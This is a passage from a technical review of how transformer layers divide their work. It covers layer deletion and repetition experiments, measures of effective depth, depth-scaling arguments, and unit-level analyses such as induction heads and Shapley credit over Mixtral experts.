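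To find out how much the choice matters, Kim and colleagues removed seven or nine layers from three models with about eight billion weights each. They chose the layers by one of two standards. The first was *perplexity* on ordinary web text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The second was how clearly the model preferred the right answer to commonsense questions. For each standard they tried seven search methods, from scoring every layer once to elaborate searches over sets of layers.

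Searches that used the perplexity standard mostly removed a continuous run of layers in the middle and later parts of the model, while those that used the question standard removed more scattered layers. The table gives results for the simplest search, with perplexity averaged over three collections of text and accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Layers removed | Standard for choosing them | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
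|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | | 10.27 | 75.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | Web-text perplexity | 21.02 | 59.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | Commonsense answers | 166.25 | 62.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | | 15.64 | 74.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | Web-text perplexity | 32.42 | 54.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | Commonsense answers | 54,071 | 53.30 |

Two versions of Qwen3 had almost the same accuracy, although one could still predict ordinary text fairly well and the other could barely do so. Neither test alone would have revealed this difference. Removing seven layers from Llama lowered its accuracy by at least 13 points under either standard, much more than one would guess from how well models tolerate the removal of a single layer.

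There is good evidence that redundancy depends on the standard, but the claim that the standard matters more than the search method is only partly right. The standard affected perplexity far more than the search method did. For accuracy, changing the standard made a difference of up to 5.76 points, and changing the search method up to 7.51. The search methods also didn't always choose similar layers. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of methods as the number of layers both removed divided by the number either removed. Under the perplexity standard, the overlap averaged 0.63 for the two Llama models but only 0.36 for Qwen3.

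Kim and colleagues also changed the text and the error measure together, so their results don't show which change was responsible, and they ran each setting with only one random seed. Their basic point would hold however much each change contributed. A layer is redundant only with respect to the output being measured, so the claim that a model does not need layer 22 is incomplete without specifying that output.

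### Running layers twice

Repeating layers gives a model more computation without any new weights. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, describes a model built this way that reached first place in mid-2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights. The model repeated a block of seven middle layers in a version of Qwen2-72B that others had fine-tuned.

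Ng had picked the block using difficult mathematics questions and a test of emotional understanding, whereas the leaderboard scored models on six other benchmarks. The top score among many blocks on a given test will be partly due to luck, and therefore too high. The leaderboard result is better evidence than the original search because its benchmarks were not used to pick the block.

The gains were uneven, however. The model's card, *RYS XLarge*, lists rises of 17.72% on a benchmark of multistep reasoning and 8.16% on mathematics, but only 0.31% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. It also lists a fall of 2.05% on the instruction-following benchmark, although Ng's forum post, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026), reported improvement on all the benchmarks. These figures come from one block in one model, a limitation that Ng recognised.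 *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026) examines whether the result was a fluke of Qwen2-72B.

Panuganti claims to have found a more general pattern. CircuitProbe runs a small sample of text through a model and uses how the layers change the residual stream to predict which blocks are worth repeating. It looks for "stability circuits", where the size of the change settles down from one layer to the next, and "magnitude circuits", where the changes are unusually large. In nine models with up to 14 billion weights, it placed stability circuits about 10 to 25% of the way through and magnitude circuits in the last 15%.

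The predictions fall in the same places in all nine models, but this is limited evidence for them, because the method always ranks some block first on each score, whether or not repeating that block helps. In eight of the nine models, the predicted magnitude circuit was simply the last three layers. Panuganti compared the predictions with the effects of repeating many different blocks in only three models.

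When Panuganti repeated one early block in Mistral 7B, the model's score on a reasoning test rose from 29.4% to 70.6%. All the reported scores fit a 17-question test, on which this would be a rise from 5 correct answers to 12. If the model had an independent 29.4% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get 12 or more right about once in 1,900 attempts. This was the best result from the 12 blocks Panuganti tried, but luck alone would still produce such a result less than 1% of the time. The repetition probably did help on those questions.

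But the improvement did not carry over to a larger test of 250 questions, where Mistral scored 47.2% with a repeated block and 52.8% without it. Qwen2.5-7B also lost slightly, while the models with three billion weights or fewer gained between 0.4 and 10 points. A gain of 0.4 points is only one extra correct answer, which is not evidence of an improvement, but TinyLlama's gain of 10 points is harder to dismiss. Panuganti suggests that repetition helps with particular reasoning skills but may disrupt other skills, such as following instructions. The small test may also have been a poor sample of reasoning questions.

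The studies disagree about where the useful layers are, partly because "useful" means something different in each.

| Study | Change to the network | Layers that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reset one layer | Early layers critical in plain networks; critical blocks spread through residual networks |
| Lad and colleagues | Delete one layer or swap two | First layer critical; last layer sensitive to swaps in some models |
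| Kim and colleagues | Delete seven or nine layers | A middle-to-late run, or scattered layers, was easiest to remove |
| Ng | Repeat a block | Seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B |
| Panuganti | Repeat a block | Early and very late layers |

A block can be both easy to delete and useful to repeat, so the rows need not contradict each other. If a block's output closely resembles its input, the later layers can work without the block, and the block can process its own output. Ng and Panuganti made the same kind of change but found the useful layers in different places. They used different models and tests, so it is impossible to tell from these results whether models really differ or whether the searches found whatever happened to help on a few questions.

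### A unit of reasoning, or a few more steps?

Ng inferred that training creates distinct functional circuits that work only as whole blocks. The main evidence was that repeating a single layer did nothing, repeating about seven helped, and repeating too many made the model worse. Panuganti likewise calls the useful blocks "reasoning circuits" and reports that their boundaries are precise.

Repetition could help for another reason. If successive layers gradually improve the same prediction, a second pass through some of them provides a few more steps of improvement, and the block need not be a unit of any kind. Let $B(h)$ be everything a block adds to the stream $h$. Running the block twice gives

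$$h + B(h) + B(h + B(h))$$

If the block responds very little to its own earlier output, the last term is close to $B(h)$, and repetition roughly doubles the block's contribution. If the block depends substantially on that output, the second pass can produce something new. Comparing a true repetition with a single pass that adds $2B(h)$ could distinguish these cases.

Lad and colleagues' repetition experiment supports the account based on extra steps, at least for late layers. They repeated each layer immediately, in the order 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, instead of repeating a whole block. This breaks up the sequence that a reasoning unit would presumably need. Yet repeating layers in the second half made the models' predictions more certain, and repeating them at around 80 to 90% of depth also improved benchmark scores. However, they show benchmark results for only three Qwen models on one test.

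Greater confidence does not fully explain those results, because multiplying all the token scores by the same number above one makes a model more confident without changing which token ranks highest. To choose a better token, the extra layers must raise some scores relative to others. Repeating late layers may therefore improve the model's choice of token as well as increase its confidence, but neither effect requires those layers to form a separate reasoning unit.

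The evidence that circuit boundaries are precise is weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers 3–6 kept the reasoning score at 100%, while repeating layers 8–11 reduced it to 94.1%. That drop is one wrong answer on a 17-question test, though Panuganti treats it as a sign of sharp sensitivity to position. In Mistral, repeating layers 17–20, in the middle of the network, also raised the score by five questions, although these layers are far from both places where CircuitProbe predicts a circuit.

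CircuitProbe's predictions are also too imprecise to support the claim. Panuganti gives the predicted early block in Mistral as layers 3–6 in one part of the paper and layers 2–5 in another, and the two predictions for Qwen2.5-7B differ as well. If moving a block by one layer removed the benefit, as Panuganti reports, these differences would determine whether the method works.

Ng's finding that repeating a single layer does nothing is stronger evidence that the block works as a unit, but it may not hold in newer models. According to a summary of *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, the most efficient change to Qwen3.5-27B improved its score on the emotional-understanding test while adding 1.56% to the model's depth, which is one layer in a 64-layer model. If the summary is accurate, repetition can help without copying a whole block of seven layers.

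The original gains were largest on multistep reasoning and mathematics, which still favours Ng's account. But a few extra steps of any kind may help most on those tasks. A stronger test would delete the same block and check whether reasoning suffers more than grammar or factual recall, and more than it does when other blocks of the same length are deleted. On questions not used to choose it, the block would also have to work better when repeated as a whole than when each of its layers runs twice in a row.

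## Do deeper layers do new work, or more of the same?

A transformer with 80 layers can perform 80 successive steps on each token, each building on earlier results. It might use the extra depth to work out things that a 40-layer model has too few steps for, or it might do the same work in smaller steps. The second possibility would fit the finding that swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of a network does little harm. A model's *effective depth* is the number of its layers that still build new intermediate results. Different measures of effective depth give very different numbers for the same model, so the measure has to be stated.

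### Measuring what a layer adds

Csordás and colleagues compare a layer's contribution with the residual stream in two ways. The first is its relative size, the length of what the layer adds divided by the length of the stream it adds to. The second is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\|a_\ell+m_\ell\|}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|} \qquad\qquad c_\ell = \frac{(a_\ell+m_\ell)\cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\|a_\ell+m_\ell\|\;\|h_{\ell-1}\|}$$

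If a stream has only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, and a layer adds $(-0.6, -0.8)$, their lengths are 5 and 1, so the update's relative size is 0.2. The dot product is $3(-0.6) + 4(-0.8) = -5$, and dividing it by $5 \times 1$ gives a cosine of −1. The update points in the opposite direction to the stream and shortens it to $(2.4, 3.2)$. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing features, a positive one as strengthening them, and one near zero as writing something new. An update of $(-0.8, 0.6)$ would also have a relative size of 0.2, but its cosine would be 0, and it would turn the stream to $(2.2, 4.6)$.

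The cosine can hide new information, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. A layer that makes both of these updates at once adds $(-1.4, -0.2)$, with a cosine of about −0.71, which looks like erasure even though half of the update is new.

Relative size has a different problem. The stream tends to get longer as layers add to it. At the start of training, normalisation makes every sublayer add a vector of about the same length. If these vectors point in unrelated directions, the stream's length grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ell}$ and relative size falls as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, from about a half at layer 4 to an eighth at layer 64. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but most training discourages this with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the growth of the stream is the structural cause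 of weak late layers. Also, a small contribution may still do useful work, as *Write Back the Δ* (2026) argues about late layers in particular.

The third measure is an intervention. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally, run it again with layer $s$ skipped, and compare what a later layer $\ell$ adds in the two runs. If $\Delta_\ell$ is its normal contribution and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ its contribution when $s$ is missing, the effect of $s$ on $\ell$ is

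$$e_{s\to\ell} = \frac{\|\Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell\|}{\|\Delta_\ell\|}$$

An effect of zero means that layer $\ell$ adds what it would have added anyway. The researchers record the largest effect over all tokens and prompts rather than the average, because a model might need some layers only for occasional deep computations.

### A change halfway through the network

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The relative size of the layers' contributions was fairly steady through the first half of the network, then dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Gradual lengthening of the stream would produce a gradual decline, so it doesn't fully explain the sudden drop. The cosine changed at about the same depth.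 Apart from the opening layers, the first half of the network mostly erased what was in the stream, and the second half mostly strengthened it.

Skipping a layer in the first half also changed what later layers added much more than skipping one in the second half did. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's predictions, so they contribute to the answer mostly without using each other's results. The logit lens fits this account, since its readings begin to approach the final prediction around the halfway point.

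To test whether the model reuses what late layers compute, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions in a text and measured the effect at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few near the top. Some decline is unavoidable, because what a layer adds at one position can reach other positions only through attention in higher layers. The last layer therefore cannot affect later positions in a fixed text at all. But Llama 70B still has 40 layers of attention after its midpoint, so the transformer's design alone does not explain a drop there.

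Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same division, as did an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The division was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, and Qwen 3 32B worked differently. Its early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens. They seemed to collect information that the model combined only from about layer 40 onwards, with one layer bringing together most of the information from earlier tokens. Late layers still had little effect on future tokens, but a split between a first half that builds and a second half that refines does not describe this model well.

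### One model, several effective depths

These results come from charts with a visible change somewhere in the middle. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned the charts into numbers, using Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They defined the end of the effective layers in three ways:

- the layer where the cosine, averaged over whole layers and their sublayers, changes from negative to positive
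- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens reading and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the five top tokens in the logit lens reading first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

Dividing by the total number of layers gives an effective depth ratio. On GSM8K, the models without instruction tuning had these ratios.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
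|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the 32B model, 17 of the 64 layers come after the useful ones by the cosine measure, but only 4 do by the overlap measure. In the 7B model, the effective layers are fewer than half of the total or nearly all of them, depending on the measure. The results differ this much because the measures track different events. The cosine shows when layers stop erasing, while the other two show when the stream starts to resemble the final answer in a form the output step can read. None of them directly detects whether a layer has built a new intermediate result.

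The cut-offs can also fail badly. For a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the KL measure gave a ratio of 0.07 on GSM8K, which would mean two effective layers out of 28, while the overlap measure gave 0.86. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit lens measures are somewhat unstable.

They conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow, so larger models simply have more layers of each kind. This is true of the instruction-tuned models, whose cosine ratios on GSM8K all lie between 0.69 and 0.75, but less clearly true of the models in the table. The evidence also covers only three depths, since the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers.

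Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase in effective depth in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. By the cosine measure on GSM8K, the DeepSeek-R1 versions had the same effective-depth ratio as the base models at two sizes, a higher one at 7B and a lower one at 32B. Their better reasoning therefore probably comes from making more passes through the layers, one for each extra token, rather than from doing more within each pass.

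### Do harder questions use more layers?

Many layers might do almost nothing on ordinary text but be used when a question needs more steps. "Who is the mother of the author of this book?" takes two steps, or *hops*, and the second depends on the result of the first. If a transformer solves it one hop at a time within a single pass, the second hop has to happen in a higher layer than the first.

Csordás and colleagues tested this with a *depth score*, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_\ell$ on later layers at future tokens:

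$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

They calculated the score for questions with different numbers of hops from the MQuAKE dataset and for problems at five levels of difficulty from the MATH dataset, using 20 random examples per level. The score did not rise with either hops or difficulty. In a separate test, they replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to find how deep into the network the model still depended on that token. On an arithmetic problem, Llama depended on all the numbers until about the middle of the network. If it were working through the problem in order, it should have depended on the numbers for the last steps until later layers. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

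Hu and colleagues likewise found no general increase in the ratio from HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, to GSM8K and then to problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition. By the KL measure, the 32B base model's ratio went from 0.95 to 0.91 to 0.94. The smallest base model's ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.82 to 0.86, though its cosine ratio stayed at 0.61.

*Turbo Connection* (2026) cites 2024 work by Biran and colleagues, which found that language models resolve the first hop of a two-hop question in lower layers and the second in higher ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models don't compose intermediate results at all, though it doesn't imply that they use more layers when there are more hops.

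Curth and colleagues used a task that gave them closer control over difficulty. Each prompt is a short story about a family with the last word missing, and the model has to supply that word, which is a family relation. In one of the shortest, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so the missing word is "daughter", Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The stories need 2 to 10 hops, contain no distracting facts, and have single-token answers. The researchers generated 100 stories for each number of hops and tested models of up to 14 billion weights from five model families.

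In most of the smaller models, logit lens readings began to favour the right answer at the same layer regardless of how many hops the story had. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for stories with fewer hops. This could mean that stories with more hops need more layers, but easy answers might also become readable early because the model can guess them. Tenney and colleagues suspected this of easy examples in BERT.

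Activation patching gave more direct evidence. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", then restored the original stream at one position and one layer to see whether the original prediction returned. They used about 30 stories per setting. If restoring the changed word's position no longer works after a certain layer, the information has moved elsewhere. In longer stories, it generally moved at an earlier layer. It also reached the final position earlier in stories about brothers and sisters, but not when the researchers repeated the test with more varied relations.

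### Why the studies disagree

Csordás and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's depth score did not rise with difficulty, while Curth and colleagues found that the same model needed more layers to reach the answers to longer stories. Differences between models therefore cannot fully explain the different results.

One possible reason is how difficulty is defined. HellaSwag and AIME differ in subject, style and answer length as well as difficulty, and a difficult mathematics problem may not require a longer chain of steps. The family stories differ mainly in the length of the chain.

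The two studies also differ in which tokens they measured. Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over all the tokens of an answer, while Curth and colleagues measured the one token where the model has to give its answer. Many tokens in an answer, such as "the" or a repeated number, take little work even when the problem is hard, so any extra depth used for a few crucial tokens would hardly affect the average.

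The measures also respond to different changes. Suppose a model spreads its work evenly over layers 20 to 40 for a short story and over layers 10 to 40 for a long one. It uses more layers for the long story, but the average layer number falls from 30 to 25. A depth score would miss this kind of adaptation or even count it as shallower processing. Curth and colleagues mostly observed this earlier start. When they applied relative size and cosine to their own stories, the results for pretrained models were mixed, which suggests that the choice of measure explains at least some of the disagreement.

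The evidence for adaptive depth is clearer in models trained on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories in two ways. *LoRA* keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, here only in the attention sublayers, while full fine-tuning changes every weight. Both kinds of model learned the task, and patching showed that they spread the work over more layers when the chain was longer. In the fully fine-tuned models, the right answer also became readable at later layers for harder stories. Even the cosine measure now showed a difference, as updates for longer chains pointed less along the existing stream.

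Full fine-tuning, however, made GPT-2 XL much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Its perplexity rose from 14.2 to more than 1,000, compared with 14.5 after LoRA. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training, which the LoRA models could still solve. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had already used all their depth on the training stories. They also think that a model that has to remain good at language in general cannot devote as many layers to one kind of reasoning.

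Csordás and colleagues found something similar in small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic. All the models used deeper layers for later steps, though the researchers examined only four examples by hand. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic raised its overall depth measures, but individual examples showed a change only in the last token or two before the answer. A transformer can therefore learn to use successive layers for successive steps, but training on general text may do little to encourage this.

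*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that, for models that infer a rule from examples in the prompt, depth helps only when one layer's result changes what information the next layer should select. If a model could collect all the evidence it needs at once, a shallow network would do as well. Patching experiments in the paper confirmed that intermediate results control what later layers select, so these models did use their layers in sequence.

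### Is a deeper model a stretched copy of a shallower one?

Csordás and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the smaller model's activations should predict those layers badly.

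Each layer of the small model best predicted the layer at the same relative depth in the large one, so a layer halfway through the small model matched one halfway through the large model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

This is reasonable evidence that the two models do things in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the larger one does nothing new. The best match for a layer can still leave part of its activations unpredicted, and any new computation would be in that part. The models also differ in width (the number of entries in the stream), so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. It covers only one pair of models because training the maps took the equivalent of 80 days on a single graphics processor.

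Deeper models perform better, even if they only spread the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance among 132 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard after they controlled for width. An explanation of effective depth therefore has to account for why spreading the same computation over more layers would help.

### Averaging out errors

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that layers help in the way that repeated measurements do. Suppose the stream needs a total change $T$, and each of $\ell$ layers attempts the whole change at $1/\ell$ of its size, with its own error $\varepsilon_i$. Together they add

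$$\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\frac{T+\varepsilon_i}{\ell} = T + \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\varepsilon_i$$

If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the last term is $\sigma^2/\ell$. Near the best possible prediction, the loss increases with the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to $1/\ell$. Going from 20 layers to 40 would halve this extra loss, and halving it again would take another 40 layers. This would explain why adding layers keeps reducing the loss, but by less each time.

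Liu and colleagues compare this *ensemble averaging* with two alternatives. In *compositional assembly*, each layer handles a higher level of abstraction than the one before. In *procedural assembly*, the layers follow a smooth path towards the answer, and a deeper network follows it in finer steps.

They first measured how far each layer turned the stream in Pythia 410M. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers turned it by similar small angles. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly proportional to $1/\ell$. This pattern counts against compositional assembly, in which a deeper model should keep the early steps of a shallower one and add new steps after them. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, so the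 path doesn't look smooth.

They then fitted a formula to 203 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes:

$$L = L_0 + A\,m^{-\alpha} + B\,\ell^{-\beta} + C\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is the model's width, $\ell$ its depth, $D$ the amount of training data, and $L_0$ the loss that no model could avoid. The fit determines $L_0$ and the other constants. The exponent for depth, $\beta$, was $1.2 \pm 0.3$, consistent with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. When Liu and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which behave differently, the exponent was $1.1 \pm 0.2$.

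The fit is less secure than its small average error of 0.4% suggests. The deeper Chinchilla models were also wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate. The precision of the exponent is unclear too, because its stated uncertainty is 0.3 but it varied by only 0.02 when the researchers refitted the formula to random resamples of the data. The law can't continue indefinitely in ordinary networks either. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), standard transformers stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single run.

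An exponent near 1 also doesn't rule out a smooth path. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers were all identical, which made its path smooth, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3 by the end. When its layers were random and unrelated, the exponent stayed near 1. The argument for averaging therefore assumes that real language models have trained long enough to get past the early stage. Weakly related updates don't rule out a smooth path either, because successive updates remained far from parallel even in the small networks that imitated one. Liu and colleagues accept that some other mechanism could produce the same results.

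They found an exception in factual recall. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", Pythia 12B relied on two groups of layers, an earlier one that retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later one that used it to produce "Seattle". They identified these groups by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on this prompt alone. Five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" too little probability for the test to work.

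Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging happens within each group of layers, while different groups do different jobs. On this view, adding layers makes the groups larger without creating new ones. This gives composition a substantial role, since the second group depends on the first, and it would also explain why layers at the same relative depth matched in the two Qwen models. But it is not clear that the layers within a group do the same work. Each restored state includes everything that earlier layers added to the stream, so restoring the state at each of several successive layers could recover the answer even if only one layer had looked up the fact.

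### Other data, and other ways of training

The late layers of language models might be weak because the models predict the next word. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Words to Amino Acids* with 26 protein models from seven families. These models treat a protein as a string of amino acids. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in hidden ones, and others use diffusion, which builds a sequence by repeatedly cleaning up a corrupted version.

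The researchers skipped layers while the models processed 40 random proteins. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on the rest of the computation, whatever the training objective, so this pattern does not require next-token prediction. It was usually clearer in larger models. In the models that do not predict the next amino acid, skipping a group of layers near the input also had little effect.

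Siji and colleagues also read a prediction from every layer and scored it on ProteinGym, which contains 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Larger models generally made most of their gains by the middle layers. In ESM3, however, performance barely improved over the first 60% of layers and then rose. ESM3 takes in a protein's three-dimensional structure as well as its sequence, and its representations of the two were very similar until about the same depth. The early layers may therefore convert the two kinds of input into a common form, while most of the prediction may happen in later layers.

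In another family, ProGen3, the weakness of late layers did not increase with model size. ProGen3 is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Siji and colleagues connect this result to evidence from *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) that such sparsity improves the use of depth in language models. That paper also reports training language models that differed only in their number of layers, from 12 to 32. The deeper models made poorer use of each layer.

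*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that models that started training with few layers and gained more as training continued used their later layers more than ordinary models of the same design. *LayerNorm Scaling*, a change to the normalisation step intended to strengthen late layers, did not have this effect in the same experiments and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. When trained from scratch, these models could answer questions with more hops if they ran for more rounds, but too many rounds limited their performance on the most complex questions.

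## Are roles held by whole layers or by other units?

Deleting or repeating a layer treats it as a single part, but a layer of a large language model contains dozens of attention heads and thousands of MLP neurons. Those parts may do unrelated jobs, so an experiment on the whole layer may measure their combined effect. A job may also need parts from several layers, in which case no single layer does it alone.

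### A job that takes two layers

Language models are good at continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, the model tends to predict B, even when the tokens are random. In small transformers with only attention sublayers, Elhage and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers.

An attention head computes a *query* $W_Q h_i$ from the stream $h_i$ at the current position, and a *key* $W_K h_j$ from the stream $h_j$ at each position $j$ up to that point. It attends most to the positions where the dot product of query and key is largest, and copies information from them into the current stream. The two heads work as follows on the sequence A B ... A.

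1. At B, a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends to the position just before and copies information about A. The stream at B now records both that the token here is B and that the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its weights make that query match keys which record A as the previous token, so the head attends to B.
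3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to into the stream at the second A, which raises the output score for B.

Let $e_B$ be the part of the stream that identifies B, and $p_A$ the part that records A as the previous token. The match in the second step is then

$$(W_Q\, e_A)\cdot\big(W_K\,(e_B + p_A)\big)$$

which is large because of $p_A$. Without the previous-token head, the key would contain only $e_B$, which has nothing to do with A. The two heads cannot share a layer, because all the heads of a layer take in the same stream before any of them has added to it.

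Removing either head stops the copying, so an ablation experiment would correctly find that copying depends on both layers. But the circuit as a whole copies sequences, not either layer by itself, and each head has a narrower role within it. The first head, for example, only records which token came before, and other heads may use that record for other purposes.

### Specialised groups inside a layer

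Some vision networks split their layers into *branches*, groups of neurons that exchange no information until the branches rejoin. The designers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, split it only to spread the work over two graphics processors, but in the first layer one branch learned to detect black-and-white edges and the other to detect colours. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same division reappears in retrained versions of AlexNet and in other networks with split early layers.

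Clearer cases appear deeper in InceptionV1, another image classifier. In one layer, all 30 neurons that responded to curves and related shapes were in a single branch containing 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Random placement would produce this less than once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Such a small probability could hardly be due to the researchers defining the categories themselves and picking out striking examples. The branch had larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves, but filter size does not fully explain the pattern, because the branch with equally large filters in the previous layer specialised in colour contrast.

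The division also exists in layers without branches, such as the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues analysed the weights between those layers and found that the main pattern of connections separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones. Branches therefore seem to make an existing division visible, and the specialised unit is a group of neurons that occupies part of one layer and part of the next.

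Language models have similar groups. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues studied the MLP neurons of two Google language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. They measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems. Most involved telling which of two senses a word had, 39 each involved judging whether factual statements of a certain type were true, and eight came from standard language tasks. For each problem, they then picked the 1% of neurons in each layer that best predicted the answers.

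In models with random weights, the neurons picked for two different problems overlapped by about 1%, as expected by chance. In the trained models the overlap was much higher, especially between problems of the same kind. For word senses and facts, the best neurons in one layer predicted about as well as the best in any other, so the choice of neurons mattered more than the choice of layer. Predictions clearly improved with depth only for the language tasks.

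In Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons for the same kind of problem tended to be in the same experts. The evidence is stronger for language tasks than for word senses. The measure of how common these specialised experts are was 0.219 for language tasks, compared with 0.003 when the researchers grouped the same trained neurons at random. For word senses, it was 0.354 compared with 0.226. The random baseline for word senses is probably high because some neurons rank highly for many word senses and make any group that contains them look specialised.

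Predicting an answer shows only that information is readable, so the researchers also disturbed the activations of the 3% of experts most closely tied to a function. Performance on that function fell nearly to chance, further than when they disturbed the same number of specialised neurons chosen individually. This is good evidence that the model relies on the groups, at least in the two encoders tested.

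### Dividing the credit among 256 experts

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, instead used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $V(S)$ be the model's score when only the units in the set $S$ are working. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

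$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[V\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-V\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ runs over every order in which the $n$ units could be switched on, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of units already on before $i$. Each unit receives the average improvement it brings when it joins.

Suppose either of two experts is enough to answer a question, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Removing one expert leaves the score unchanged, so ablating them one at a time gives neither any credit. The Shapley value averages how much each expert raises the score when added, over both possible orders. The first expert added raises the score by 1 and the second by 0, so each receives a credit of one half.

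Dixit and colleagues applied this method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. They sampled 1,000 orderings of the 256 experts, which took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Early layers contributed to all three kinds of task they tested, but the later layers that contributed differed between kinds of task.

| Task | Layers whose experts contributed most |
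|---|---|
| Adding, subtracting and multiplying large numbers | Middle layers, after the shared early ones |
| Identifying the language of a sentence | First few layers, with a moderate contribution from the middle |
| Naming capital cities | First and last layers, with little from the middle |

In layers 0 to 5, largely the same experts contributed to every task. In later layers, the experts that mattered for one arithmetic task also mattered for other arithmetic tasks, but not for language or facts. This is some of the best evidence that different depths have different roles. However, the tests were small, with 30 problems for each kind of arithmetic and 15 sentences per language. They also measured each expert's contribution by adding it to a model missing, on average, half of the other experts, so many of the measurements come from badly damaged models.

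The layer averages also hide large differences between experts. The first layer appeared exceptionally important, but nearly all of its contribution came from one expert. Removing that expert lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the layer's other seven made little difference. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, removing one high-contributing expert did about as much harm as removing the 70 that contributed least.

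### Where does a model keep a fact?

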